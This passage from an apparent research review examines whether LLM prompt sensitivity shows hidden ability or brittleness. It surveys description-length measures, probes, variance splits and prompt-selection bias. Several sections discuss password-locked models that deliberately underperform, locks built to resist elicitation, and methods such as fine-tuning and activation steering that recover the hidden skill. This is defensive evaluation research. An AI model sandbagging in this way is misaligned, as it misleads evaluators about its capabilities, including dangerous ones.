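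*Bits That Count* (ICML 2026) applies EDL to several model families and tasks, including arithmetic, science questions and reading comprehension. In many cases, a few bits from a single example brought out a large part of a model's best performance. Teaching a new ability to a comparable level took orders of magnitude more information.

On its own, this result would be open to a charge of circularity, since the researchers could simply call an ability new whenever it took many bits to learn. Donoway and colleagues describe two controls that help to answer it:

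- The researchers first taught models a skill, such as multiplication written with an operator sign, and then trained them on a task that had previously needed teaching. The information needed fell by a factor of about 10 to 100, and the pattern changed to the one expected for an existing ability.
- They shuffled the training labels at random, which left nothing useful to learn. EDL fell almost to zero, so it doesn't just measure the amount of training.

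The first control matters more because the researchers had put the skill into certain models themselves, so they knew which ones had it. Tests on models with deliberately hidden abilities support the same conclusion. On tasks with long answers, *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) found that a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance.

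Existing ability may also explain why the same training helps some models and not others. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* reports that fine-tuning on 29 pieces of written reasoning from DeepSeek R1 gave the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 substantial reasoning performance, while the versions with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters gained little or got worse. The large model still improved substantially when the researchers trained 0.03% as many parameters, so its advantage didn't come from having more capacity to store what the training taught.

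However, large models might learn more from each example. And 29 examples may not be a small amount of information, because one piece of written reasoning can run to thousands of words. To know how much the model learned from them, we would have to measure it in bits.

### What the count leaves out

EDL concerns fine-tuning, but someone could calculate a similar sum for a few-shot prompt, using the model's loss on each solved example given the ones before it. The experiments don't show that this sum would distinguish an existing ability from a new one. A sum over only the answers would also miss any help in the surrounding text, such as the written method that helped GPT-4 stack blocks.

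EDL also depends on the training method. Suppose the first model in the example above had trained in such small steps that its loss took all 100 examples to fall. Its EDL would have been about 90 bits, the same as for the model that had to learn the subject. Researchers therefore have to use the same training method when they compare EDL values. The order of the examples also affects EDL, so a single run gives only an estimate.

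Learning a format can look like bringing out an ability. Suppose a model has to answer four-option questions with "The answer is" followed by its choice, and the evaluator counts the loss on every word. Before training, the loss is 10 bits on the fixed words and 2 bits on the choice. One example teaches the model the fixed words, which reduces its total loss from 12 bits to 2, but the model is still guessing among the four options. Donoway and colleagues recommend counting only the loss on the answer itself, which would give an EDL of zero here.

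A model can also get a low EDL by learning something new but simple. If the right option in the training and test questions always happened to be C, a model might learn that rule from a handful of examples and finish with a low loss and a low EDL, even though it hadn't known the answers beforehand. A low EDL means that the training answers supplied little information, which is good evidence of an existing ability only if the task is too complicated to learn from so little.

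### What remains of the Clever Hans objection

The objection is strongest when a person reacts to each answer. Evaluators can avoid this by choosing the prompt before they see the test questions and having a program mark the answers. The invented planet test meets these conditions if nobody chose the number format by looking at the results.

Prompts that contain a method or closely matching examples are more open to the objection that the prompt supplies the ability. GPT-4's 59.3% on single stacks shows that it could often follow a method it was given, but not that it could find one itself. For a safety evaluator, it then matters who has to supply the method. If only a computer security expert could write the prompt that gets a model to break into a network, the model adds less danger in a beginner's hands. But if the prompt works on new targets, the expert has to write it only once, and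 anyone can copy it.

The results on random labels and EDL make it unlikely that prompts and training examples usually supply the whole ability. These results don't settle Kambhampati's broader claim that language models retrieve and recombine text instead of reasoning. In his view, fine-tuning a model on planning problems only turns planning into a kind of memory. Donoway and colleagues accept that EDL can't be used to distinguish understanding from memorisation or pattern matching, because it measures only how much better the model predicts.

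If every success counts as retrieval, no result can count against his claim. The claim that some untried prompt would always work has the same weakness. His group's renaming test avoids this problem because it makes retrieval much harder while leaving the planning unchanged. GPT-4 failed that test. o1 passed it once the prompt set out the rules in a better form, unless the scoring change explains most of the gain. The result would be more convincing with new names, since the ones used had been public since 2023.

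## Can a hidden ability be checked directly?

When a better prompt raises a model's score, the higher score doesn't show whether the model had the ability all along, so researchers have looked for evidence that doesn't depend on scores from ordinary prompts. Some plant an ability in a model, so they know it is there, and test which methods bring it out. Others look for signs of the ability in the numbers a model computes before it answers.

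### Planted abilities

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Ryan Greenblatt, Fabien Roger and colleagues trained models to do a task well only when the prompt contained a password. Without it, the models imitated a much weaker model. An evaluator who doesn't know the password sees only poor answers. The researchers know what the model can do, so they can measure how much of the ability a method recovers without the password:

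recovery = (score with the method − locked score) / (score with the password − locked score)

The main experiments used models with about 7 billion parameters and four tasks: writing programs, solving mathematics problems, explaining the mistake in a faulty program, and answering MMLU questions. On the first three, which need long answers, fine-tuning on four good demonstrations worked almost as well as fine-tuning on 512. Scores came close to those achieved with the password on every task except the explanations. MMLU took a few hundred examples, perhaps because each answer is a single letter. A choice among four letters conveys at most 2 bits, while a whole program provides much more information about the kind of answer wanted.

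In the coding task, the four demonstrations are unlikely to have taught the locked model to program. The researchers had trained the weak model it imitated on the strong model's solutions to nearly 400 problems, and that model was still a poor programmer. The comparison is rough, because the weak model was smaller, with 1 billion parameters, and may have learned less from each example.

Fine-tuning on one kind of problem usually unlocked the others too, even when each kind had its own password. Poor demonstrations were a bigger obstacle. When an older, weaker model wrote the demonstrations, scores stayed below the level reached with the password, however many the researchers used. This could be a problem for evaluators if a model is better at a task than anyone who could write demonstrations for it.

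Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and learns from those marked correct. This recovered most of the lost performance on programs and explanations. It did worse on mathematics, where the locked model produced too few correct solutions to learn from.

### Which methods work

In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) compared fine-tuning with methods that leave a model's parameters unchanged. They used programming problems and multiple-choice questions related to weapons of mass destruction. They gave some models an ordinary password lock and others a harder lock that they built to resist elicitation.

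The researchers' online summary of *The Elicitation Game* ranks fine-tuning as the most effective way to bring out hidden abilities. Few-shot prompts worked moderately well, as did prefilling, in which the evaluator writes the first words of the model's reply. Activation steering, which alters the model's internal numbers while it runs, worked poorly. Results also varied greatly by task. Prompting methods brought out the knowledge needed for the multiple-choice questions under both locks. On programming problems with the harder lock, only fine-tuning and a related kind of training that discourages refusals succeeded, so an evaluator who tried only prompts would have missed the hidden skill.

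Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test, motivates much of this research, but researchers can try the methods on an ability hidden for any reason. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) also reports that prefilling recovers only part of a planted ability.

Steering has since produced better results. Ordinary steering pushes a model's internal state by a fixed amount in some direction. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) instead measured where that state lay on a line between locked and unlocked, then set it to the unlocked value. This recovered 94% to 101% of the gap on multiple-choice questions in eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, about as much as fine-tuning.

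Their measurements suggest why cruder steering fails. In one small Qwen model, the locked position was −28 and the unlocked position 68. Accuracy stayed low for the first part of the way and then rose steeply, with the midpoint of the rise about 61% of the way along:

−28 + 0.61 × (68 + 28) ≈ 31

Setting the position to 0, a common form of steering, moves the state only 29% of the way, so it recovered little.

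However, researchers need the password, or some other way of getting honest answers, to find the unlocked position. Without either, recovery fell to about 28%. Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *Activation Flow*, avoided this requirement by calculating the change from 40 questions with known answers. Average accuracy on new school science questions rose from 5% to 85% across six locked models, compared with 88% after fine-tuning and 92% without the lock. Forty answers to four-option questions contain at most 80 bits of information, far too little to teach school science.

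In these models, however, the locked score already showed the ability. A model that doesn't know the answers will usually score near 25%, as it would by guessing. A model can hardly score 5% on new questions unless something in it distinguishes the right answers from the wrong ones.

Le and colleagues built a harder lock, and neither steering nor fine-tuning recovered more than 19% of the gap, even though the model still had the ability and did well with the password. On the version that Hofstätter and colleagues had released, steering seemed to recover 89% when the researchers looked only at the answer letter. Recovery was 35% when the model also had to write coherent text, so much of the apparent success was due to the scoring method.

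### How natural is a planted ability?

Greenblatt and colleagues consider an ability hidden from an evaluator if some reasonable prompt would show it but the evaluator doesn't know which. A reasonable prompt doesn't supply the ability itself, so it could ask a model to imitate a professional translator but couldn't include a French–English dictionary. By this definition, the invented planet model's extra ability is hidden from anyone who has tried only the letter format, because the number format reveals it as a password would.

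The resemblance is limited, because a planted ability may depend on one simple switch, while a natural one may depend on the context in complicated ways. The researchers have also just trained the model to do the task well with the password, so the good behaviour may be unusually easy to bring back. In an experiment with tiny models and a made-up task, Greenblatt and colleagues found that locks built in from the start of training took two to four times as many examples to undo as locks added to a finished model.

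In another respect, planted abilities may be harder to reach, because training against a particular way of answering could make that answer harder to bring out than it is in an ordinary model. Nobody trained the planet model to fail with letters, so rewording the question might be enough there.

These differences affect what an evaluator can conclude from a failure. Suppose there is an even chance that a model has an ability, and that fine-tuning brings out 95% of such abilities. If fine-tuning fails, the chance that the ability is there drops to 0.05 / 1.05, or about 5%. But if the 95% comes from planted cases and the true figure for natural ones is 50%, the chance is still 0.5 / 1.5, or 33%. Tests on planted models can measure a method's success rate, but they can't show how well that rate carries over to natural cases or how many ordinary models have hidden abilities.

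### What a probe can show

Looking inside an ordinary model avoids the problem of artificial locks. A linear probe, the kind of classifier that Pecher and colleagues trained on each layer, works on the numbers a model has computed for a token, 3,584 of them per layer in one 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. It multiplies each number *h* by a weight *w*, adds up the results with a constant *b*, and converts the total into a probability:

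P(true) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b))

To train a probe on planet questions, a researcher would give the model many questions paired with right or wrong answers and adjust the probe's weights until it could tell the right answers from the wrong ones. The researcher would then test the probe on questions it had not seen. If it ranks the right answer, Mercury, above Venus on one of these, the model's internal state contains information about which answer is right.

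Even when a probe finds information in a model's internal state, the model may not use it. A doctor can estimate a child's age from a hand X-ray, but the child doesn't use those bones to answer when asked their age. A probe can also succeed by picking up something simpler than the researcher intended, such as words that tend to occur in one class of examples. To show that the model uses what a probe detects, researchers have to change that part of the internal state and see whether the output changes as expected.

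*Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026) illustrates both problems. The researchers tested whether four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters represent which of three things a user's request requires: information from outside, processing such as arithmetic, or a change to the outside world. A request to pay the highest utility bill due this month requires all three. Probes got all three labels right for 92% to 95% of requests. When the researchers asked the models for the labels, with four solved examples in the prompt, the models scored only 54% to 69%.

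Classifiers given only the text of the requests scored 83% to 86%, so surface wording could account for much of the probes' success. It can't easily account for all of it, because on requests with deliberately misleading wording, the probes scored 58% to 62% and the text classifiers 36% to 39%.

The comparison between the probes and the models' answers is also uneven. The probes learned the researchers' categories from 1,600 labelled requests, while the models had a description and four examples. Some of the category rules are conventions. For instance, "find a hotel" doesn't count as changing the world, even if the user plans to book one. Llama scored 98% on that category, against 99% for its probe, and fell furthest behind on whether a request needed outside information. Clearer instructions might therefore close part of the gap. Choo and colleagues did not test whether the models use the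 probed information when they choose a tool.

### Knowing an answer but never giving it

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, offer stronger evidence of hidden knowledge. They asked three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 questions on who someone married, who wrote a book, which company made a product and which label released a record. For each question they drew 1,000 answers from the model and added the correct one if it was missing. They define a model's knowledge of an answer by how well some method ranks the candidates:

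knowledge = pairs in which the right answer ranks above the wrong one / all pairs of a right and a wrong answer

The paper compares a probe with several methods based on the model's output probabilities. One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. Google's Gemma 2 evidently mixed up the bus with BMW's B58 engine. The table shows its scores for six answers.

| Answer | Right? | Probability of writing it | Probability of calling it true | Probe's score |
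|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |

Two right answers and four wrong ones make eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The model's probability of writing an answer ranks three pairs correctly, its probability of calling an answer true ranks five, and the probe ranks all eight. Across all the questions, the probe's knowledge score was on average 40% higher than the best output method's. The difference was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama.

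On 9% of questions, the model never produced the right answer in 1,000 attempts, yet the probe ranked that answer above every wrong one. More sampling is therefore unlikely to bring out all of a model's knowledge. When the researchers used the probe to choose among the model's own answers, accuracy rose from 21.2% to 23.7%. It reached 32.0% when they added the right answer wherever the model had not produced it.

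That last gain required someone who already knew the answer, so it shows that the model's internal state can help recognise a fact the model can't produce. The ranking is also a lenient test of knowledge. The probe gave Volvo Buses less than a 50% chance of being right, but still scored perfectly because it rated every wrong answer as less likely.

A better prompt could draw out part of this knowledge. In every setting the researchers tried, asking the model whether a given answer was true worked better than using the probability that it would write that answer. That helps explain Llama's small gap. But they used only one wording of each question, so their results don't show whether the hidden knowledge would persist if the questions were reworded.

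### When the wording becomes unfamiliar

In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) investigated whether models have stable knowledge that they apply unreliably, or whether the knowledge itself depends on the wording. They altered true and false statements with typos, stray punctuation, unusual word order or translation into French and Spanish. They tested ten models, ranging from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters.

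To measure how unfamiliar a text was to a model, they used perplexity:

perplexity = e^(−average log-probability of each token)

If a model gives every token a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10. Less familiar text has a higher perplexity.

On simple facts in their original wording, probes on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored a random true statement above a random false one at least 96% of the time. As the statements' perplexity rose, that figure fell towards the 50% expected from guessing. The same decline occurred, at different rates, with other models and datasets, and also when the researchers asked the model directly whether a statement was true. They trained a new probe for each altered version, so the decline doesn't come from applying probes trained on clean text to messy text.

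The decline was at least as steep on MMLU questions that the model had answered correctly in their normal form. A right answer on a benchmark therefore doesn't guarantee that the model represents the fact stably. The decline was fairly small in sociology and marketing but sharp in world history, perhaps partly because world history questions are long.

This is the most direct support for the brittleness reading, but damaged text could explain some of it. If typos make a name unreadable, even an expert can't judge the statement. Damaged text doesn't explain the effect of translation as well, since translation should keep the meaning. Translation weakened the probes a good deal even though perplexity hardly rose, so unfamiliar wording can't be the whole cause either.

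The results are consistent with ordinary tests, where garbled words did more lasting harm than new instructions. When Pecher and colleagues changed the instruction but not the film review, probes on the middle layers usually did about equally well. Haller and colleagues changed the statement itself.

### Why equal meanings give unequal outputs

Liu and Chu offer a mathematical account of how prompts with the same meaning can lead to different outputs. Take two such prompts, and let Δh be the difference between their internal states at some layer. For a small difference, the change in the log-probability of the right next token is approximately the gradient times Δh. The gradient measures how strongly the log-probability responds to a small change in each number. This puts a limit on the change:

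|change in log-probability| ≤ length of the gradient × length of Δh

If both prompts produced nearly the same internal state, the limit would be close to zero and the model would have to treat them almost alike. Liu and Chu found the opposite in 11 models with up to 4 billion parameters. In a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, the distance between prompts grew from almost nothing in the first layers to about 70 in the last. If the gradient length were 0.05, an invented value, the limit would be 0.05 × 70 = 3.5, which would allow the probability of the right token to change by a factor of e^3.5, or about 33.

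The limit is the most the outputs could differ, and the real difference may be much smaller. If the two states differ only in a direction that doesn't affect the answer, the output stays nearly the same, however far apart they are. A distance of 70 may also be too large for an approximation that assumes small differences. Still, models with a higher average limit tended to be more sensitive to prompts than others in the same series. When Liu and Chu forced the internal states of two prompts to match at one layer, sensitivity fell. Some of that drop is to be expected, because matching the states removes much of what could make the outputs differ.

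An image classifier brings pictures of the same kind of object closer together as it processes them, but a language model may need to keep prompts apart. In the planet test, it has to continue one prompt with "B" and the other with "2", so it can't treat them as identical even if it has identified Mercury as the answer in both cases.

Among changes to a few words, typos changed the model's internal state the most, followed by odd spacing and punctuation, and then paraphrases. Typos break words into unfamiliar tokens, while paraphrases leave most tokens unchanged. In nearly all the models, the template had more influence than the question on the raw scores from which the model computes its probabilities. This helps to explain why small models are so sensitive to format, but it doesn't show whether a model computed an answer and then lost it or never had one.

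### Which reading each result favours

| Evidence | Parameters | Tasks | Reading it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted abilities | mostly 1.5 to 32 billion | Multiple choice, programs, mathematics | Hidden capacity, as a possibility |
| Gekhman and colleagues | 7 to 9 billion | Recalling obscure facts | Hidden capacity |
| Choo and colleagues | 7 to 9 billion | Classifying requests | Hidden capacity, weakly |
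| Haller and colleagues | 1 to 70 billion | Telling true statements from false ones | Brittleness |
| Liu and Chu | up to 4 billion | Mostly multiple choice | Neither |

The evidence for hidden capacity comes mainly from clearly worded questions, and the evidence for brittleness from altered statements. A model could therefore encode more knowledge than its answer to a clear question shows, and still fail to recognize the same fact when the wording is strange enough.

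These findings are hard to extend to the frontier models of 2026. In Haller and colleagues' tests, larger models did not clearly have more stable knowledge. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model declined fastest when measured with one kind of probe, but larger Llama models held up slightly better when the researchers asked them directly. Outside evaluators also can't run probes on most commercial models, because companies rarely give them access to the models' internal states.

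## What analysis would separate the two readings?

The scores of 40% and 80% in the invented planet test are compatible with both readings. To separate them, an evaluator needs information that two totals don't contain, such as whether the same questions succeed under every good prompt and whether the better format still works when the questions change. A study of the planet model could collect it in five steps:

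1. Put the 200 questions to the model under 20 prompts, ten with lettered options and ten with numbered ones, and run every combination five times.
2. Work out how much of the variation in the answers comes from the questions, the prompts, the pairing of the two, and chance.
3. Choose the best prompt on half of the questions and score it on the other half.
4. Try that prompt on new questions and changed versions of the task, and compare it with prompts that contain no knowledge of the subject.
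5. Report the spread of scores over many prompts.

Researchers already use repeated runs, variance splits, held-out selection and multi-prompt scores. The changed tasks and knowledge-free prompts in step 4 are proposals that extend the checks Harding and Sharadin suggested. The predictions for each reading are inferences from how it explains the 40-point gap, not published findings. A person or a reliable judge model should reread the answers before the other steps, because a scoring artefact would make those steps pointless.

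### Four parts of the variance

As in *Brittlebench*, right answers count as 1 and wrong ones as 0. The variance of the resulting 20,000 numbers splits into four parts:

total variance = V_item + V_prompt + V_item×prompt + V_repeat

- V_item is large if some questions are easier than others under every prompt.
- V_prompt is large if some prompts raise or lower the score on all questions alike.
- V_item×prompt is large if each prompt helps with some questions and hurts others.
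- V_repeat is large if answers differ between identical runs.

*Brittlebench* ran each version of a question once and counted everything except V_item as the effect of the prompt. The finer split needs repeated runs. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), which uses three runs per combination, explains that a single run can't separate the most detailed interaction from noise. The runs also need to sample outputs randomly. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, warns that greedy decoding hides a model's uncertainty without removing it.

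Suppose the planet model still averages 40% with letters and 80% with numbers when randomness is switched on. Two different models could produce these scores.

The blocked model can answer the same 160 of the 200 questions throughout. It gets all 160 right under every numbered prompt, but under any lettered prompt it gets each of them right on only half of the runs. It always misses the other 40.

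The scattered model also gets 160 questions right under each numbered prompt and 80 under each lettered one, but the questions it gets right under each prompt look like a separate random draw. It gives the same answers when the evaluator repeats a prompt.

| Part | Blocked model | Scattered model |
|---|---|---|
| V_item | 0.09 | 0 |
| V_prompt | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| V_item×prompt | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| V_repeat | 0.10 | 0 |
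| Total | 0.24 | 0.24 |

V_prompt is the same under both readings because it depends only on the prompts' average scores. Half of the prompts score 0.2 above the overall mean of 0.6 and half score 0.2 below, which gives 0.2² = 0.04. The two readings differ in the other rows.

The hidden-capacity reading predicts something like the blocked model. If the lettered prompts obstruct an ability the model already has, they should lower the score on every question it can answer, and it should get the same questions right under each numbered prompt. The brittleness reading predicts something closer to the scattered model, where success depends on an accidental match between a question and a layout. Counting the questions answered correctly under all ten numbered prompts is enough to tell the two models apart. The blocked model gets 160 right, while the scattered model gets only about 200 × 0.8¹⁰ ≈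 21.

Only the repeated runs can distinguish the scattered model from one that picks its answer anew each time and has a 40% or 80% chance of being right.

Neither pattern is conclusive. An able model would also show scattered successes on questions at the edge of its ability, so the evaluator should check whether the flips are concentrated on the hardest questions. A model could also look blocked because it had memorised the questions in a numbered layout. *What Did I Do Wrong?* (Errica, Sanvito and colleagues, 2025) proposes a sensitivity measure that needs no answer key and also catches changes from one wrong answer to another. In the planet test, for instance, it would reveal that the model kept choosing the same wrong planet under every lettered prompt.

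### What published splits show

Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out this kind of analysis in 1972 for measurements of human behaviour. NIST, the US standards agency, has demonstrated a related method on AI tests and considers it promising. Its 2026 *New Report* describes two tasks, reading simple tables and judging whether arguments were logically valid, on which a group of models averaged roughly 83%. The models were more consistent on each table question than on each logic question, but the table questions differed more from one another, which the averages don't show.

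The split also shows what an evaluator should buy more of. Leaving out other factors, such as the choice of model, Messing's formula for the uncertainty of an average score is:

variance of the average = V_item / N + V_prompt / P + V_item×prompt / (N × P) + V_repeat / (N × P × R)

N is the number of questions, P the number of prompts and R the number of runs. Testing the blocked model with one randomly chosen prompt gives a standard error of about 20 points, and raising the number of questions from 200 to 2,000 hardly changes it. With 20 prompts and 200 questions, the standard error falls to about 5 points. Extra runs reduce only the error from V_repeat. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) reports intraclass correlations of 0.59 to 0.95 on one programming benchmark, meaning that 59% to 95% of the variance came from differences between problems, which rerunning can't reduce.

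Comparing prompts on the same questions also makes small differences easier to detect. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) reports that on a set of 164 programming problems, two models that score about 50% must differ by 11 points to be distinguishable if the analysis treats their questions as unrelated. Comparing the models problem by problem and averaging over repeated runs reduces this to between 2 and 4 points. The same reasoning applies to one model under two prompts.

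When Messing split the variance on MMLU, prompts mattered little. Four prompts scored between 83.9% and 85.3%. All the terms involving prompts together contributed 2.7% of the variance of the average score, while differences between questions contributed about 80%. Messing had left out a fifth prompt. It didn't tell the model to answer with a letter, so many replies were cut off before the answer. Counting those replies as wrong would have raised the prompts' share from 2.7% to 70%.

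That fifth prompt is a real case of many questions failing together because an instruction was missing. An evaluator who finds a large V_prompt should therefore read the model's replies before drawing a conclusion about ability. Sometimes the cause lies inside the model. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, repaired some failing prompts for simple tasks, such as naming antonyms or capital cities, by strengthening an internal signal that successful prompts for the same task also produced.

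*On the Brittleness of LLMs* (Hergert, Berend and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest published example of the scattered pattern. The researchers asked seven models whether a short list contained a given item, using more than 60 million prompts. Accuracy averaged 98.6%, but the errors changed with the order of the list and the format of the prompt. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters correctly answered that "East" was not among hearts, clubs and spades, but got it wrong when the list read hearts, spades, clubs. The questions a model got wrong in plain English were often not the ones it got wrong when the researchers wrote the task as computer code.

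Hergert and colleagues conclude that the models' grasp of sets is fragmented at best. That describes the errors fairly, since the task is easy. But some of their prompt designs produced perfect accuracy, and a proponent of the hidden-capacity reading would start from those results.

The size of the prompt effect depends heavily on the task. In *From Canonical to Complex* (2025), 17 prompts for the same thermodynamics questions scored between 36% and 54%, a range clearly larger than the variation between runs. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), prompts accounted for 36% of the variance in the originality of answers, nearly as much as the choice of model. Some of those prompts worked much better with particular models.

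The split should be based on whether answers are right or wrong, not on the raw next-token scores that Liu and Chu analysed, because those scores depend on which label the prompt asks for.

### Luck in choosing a prompt

Suppose the evaluator found the number format by testing 100 prompts and keeping the winner. Some of its lead may be luck. Take 100 prompts that all have a true accuracy of 60%, test each on 200 questions, and assume that their errors are independent. The standard error of each score is:

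√(0.6 × 0.4 / 200) ≈ 0.035, or 3.5 points

Messing calculates the expected inflation of the best of K scores by multiplying the standard error by the average maximum of K standard normal draws. For 100 draws the average maximum is 2.51, so the top-scoring prompt will, on average, look about 8.7 points better than it is. Someone who reported its score would claim nearly 69% for a prompt no better than the other 99.

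The errors are rarely independent in practice, because all the prompts face the same questions and share much of their luck. That usually makes the inflation smaller. A textbook inequality gives a ceiling that holds whatever the prompts' true accuracies are and however their errors are related. The winner's expected inflation over K prompts and n independently drawn questions is at most √(ln K / 2n), which here is:

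√(ln 100 / 400) ≈ 0.107, or 10.7 points

The lettered prompt might have been unlucky too, so luck could widen the gap between the highest and lowest of the 100 scores by twice that on average, or about 21 points. The gap in the planet test is 40 points. If all 100 prompts were equally good, the chance of a gap that large would be less than 1 in 40,000. So luck does not explain the planet model's two scores, though it could explain most of a 15-point gain found in the same way.

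The ceiling applies only to a list that the evaluator fixed before seeing any results. Many automatic methods rewrite the prompt after each round of scores, which gives lucky gains more chances to accumulate. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, had Qwen models revise their own instructions and keep any version that scored higher. When each round was scored on 16 questions, the final score was 13 to 20 points above the accuracy on held-out questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

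The solution is to choose the prompt on one half of the questions and score it on the other. For the same reason, Mizrahi and colleagues advise developers to check a winning prompt on a new sample. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains that changing only the prompt does not train the model on the questions, so this problem is different from memorised test answers.

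Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, measured the effect of choosing a prompt and scoring it on the same data, using eleven open models on mathematics and law questions. They compared each reported score with a reference that weights all the shortlisted prompts by their performance. Scores from the data used for selection were on average 1.9 points above the reference, ranging from 1.0 to 3.1 depending on the subject and search method. Choosing the prompt on one half of the data and scoring it on the other reduced the average gap to 0.8 points.

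The remaining 0.8 points need not be luck. Their formula gives a prompt that scores 10 points higher than another only about 11% more weight, so the reference is close to a plain average of the shortlist. A winner that really is better than the rest should beat that average. The drop of about one point is a better estimate of how much luck had added.

Splitting the questions makes the final score less precise. With only 100 questions left for that score, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of 4 points. The evaluator can swap the halves and average the two results, or average over ten random splits, as Zhang and colleagues do.

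For the planet model, both readings predict that the winning prompt will still score about 80% on the other half, because even the scattered model averages 80% under every numbered prompt. This step therefore can't distinguish between the two readings, but it does rule out a third explanation, that there was no real gap.

### Does the winning prompt work elsewhere?

The held-out half comes from the same set of questions, which may have been in the model's training data, so the next test uses new questions about the planets, written after the model's training ended. If the number format works because the model memorized a quiz in that layout, the format should help less on the new questions. If the format works by removing an obstacle, it should help about as much as before. NIST similarly distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on one fixed set of questions, from generalized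 accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of questions that the set represents.

Changing the task gives a harder test. Suppose the evaluator reverses every question, so that "the least time to go round the Sun" becomes "the most time" and the old answer is always wrong. A model that understands the questions should still score near 80%, and one that guesses should score about 25%. A model that matches familiar parts of the question to a memorized answer would still output Mercury here and score close to 0% overall. A score well below chance would be strong evidence for the brittleness reading, because guessing would almost never produce it on 200 questions.

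Reversed questions may be harder in any format, so a fall from 80% to 70% with the number format means little without the lettered prompts as a control. If accuracy with the lettered prompts also fell, from 40% to 30%, the number format kept its full 40-point advantage.

The evaluator should also find out how little the prompt needs to contain. The number format offers no facts about planets, but suppose the only prompt to reach 80% also listed the planets in order of their distance from the Sun. That list would answer many of the questions by itself. To measure its contribution, the evaluator could replace it with an equally long passage about something else. The model didn't need the facts if the score stays at 80%, but the prompt supplied them if the score falls to 40%. Researchers can use description-length measurements to study a similar question about fine-tuning.

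Published evidence suggests that good prompts carry over poorly between subjects and models. In *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested 15 open models on the 57 subjects of MMLU with 100 templates. Even for the most consistent model, template rankings agreed only weakly across subjects, with a Kendall's W of 0.45. The best templates also differed between models.

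Within a single subject, the best and worst templates were typically about 10 points apart. Averaged over all subjects, the differences were fairly small, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct came first with every template. Random changes in which questions the model gets right could produce this pattern on their own. If each template makes the answers to 30% of questions right or wrong at random, the best and worst of 100 templates will be about 9 points apart in an average subject of about 246 questions, but only about 1 point apart over all 14,000 questions.

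Much of the apparent preference for particular templates may come from small samples. Real preferences that differ between subjects would also average out across subjects. Testing the winning template on new questions from the same subject would distinguish these explanations. But scattered flips couldn't produce a 40-point gap that appeared under all ten numbered prompts.

### A hundred templates for the price of two

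Twenty prompts may be too few to find a good one. Testing 100 prompts on 200 questions takes 20,000 answers, which soon gets expensive with paid models. Maia Polo and colleagues developed PromptEval, which estimates all 100 scores from a small fraction of those answers. On MMLU, it did this accurately with as many answers as two single-prompt tests. For the planet model, that would be 400 answers, or four per prompt.

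Four answers say almost nothing about a prompt when taken alone. PromptEval gets more out of them by using a model from educational testing, where examiners have long had to compare pupils who sat different papers. In its simplest form it works like this:

1. Collect answers so that every prompt and every question appears about equally often.
2. Estimate a strength for each prompt and a difficulty for each question from the formula P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^−(strength − difficulty)).
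3. Use the formula to predict the answers that nobody collected.
4. Average the real and predicted answers for each prompt, and sort the 100 averages.

A prompt of strength 1 has a 73% chance of success on a question of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance on one of difficulty 2. Success on a hard question raises a prompt's estimated strength more than success on an easy one. More elaborate versions of the model also use the prompt's text or features such as the number of line breaks, so that results for one prompt also affect the estimates for similar prompts.

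Maia Polo and colleagues found that PromptEval easily estimated scores near the middle of the range but needed more answers to estimate the extremes, which include the rare good prompts that matter most to a safety evaluator. Its formula also has no term for a prompt that suits some questions and not others. PromptEval could show that the scattered model's prompts range from 40% to 80%, but not that each succeeds on different questions. A sensible approach would be to survey 100 prompts with PromptEval and then run the full design, with repeats, on the 20 most informative. The highest-scoring prompt would still need a held-out test because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, PromptEval doesn't correct for selection.

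### Best, mean and worst

With a whole distribution of scores, the evaluator has to choose which of them to report. Mizrahi and colleagues, who recommend the maximum for a single application and the mean for model developers, combine the two for a product that has to be both good and steady, such as a general chatbot:

combined score = maximum × (1 − (maximum − mean))

Maia Polo and colleagues suggest the 5% quantile, the score that about 5% of prompt templates fall at or below, as a measure of what an unskilled user might get. They interpret the 95% quantile as what an expert prompt writer could achieve.

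Now suppose that a survey of the planet model finds only four prompts out of 100 that score 80%, while the other 96 score 40%. These are the possible summaries:

| Question | Score to report | Result |
|---|---|---|
| What could a determined search get out of the model? | Maximum, rechecked on held-out questions | 80% |
| What would an expert prompt writer achieve? | 95% quantile | 40% |
| How does the model do across many phrasings? | Mean | 41.6% |
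| What might an unskilled user get? | 5% quantile | 40% |
| Is the model both good and steady? | Combined score | 49% |

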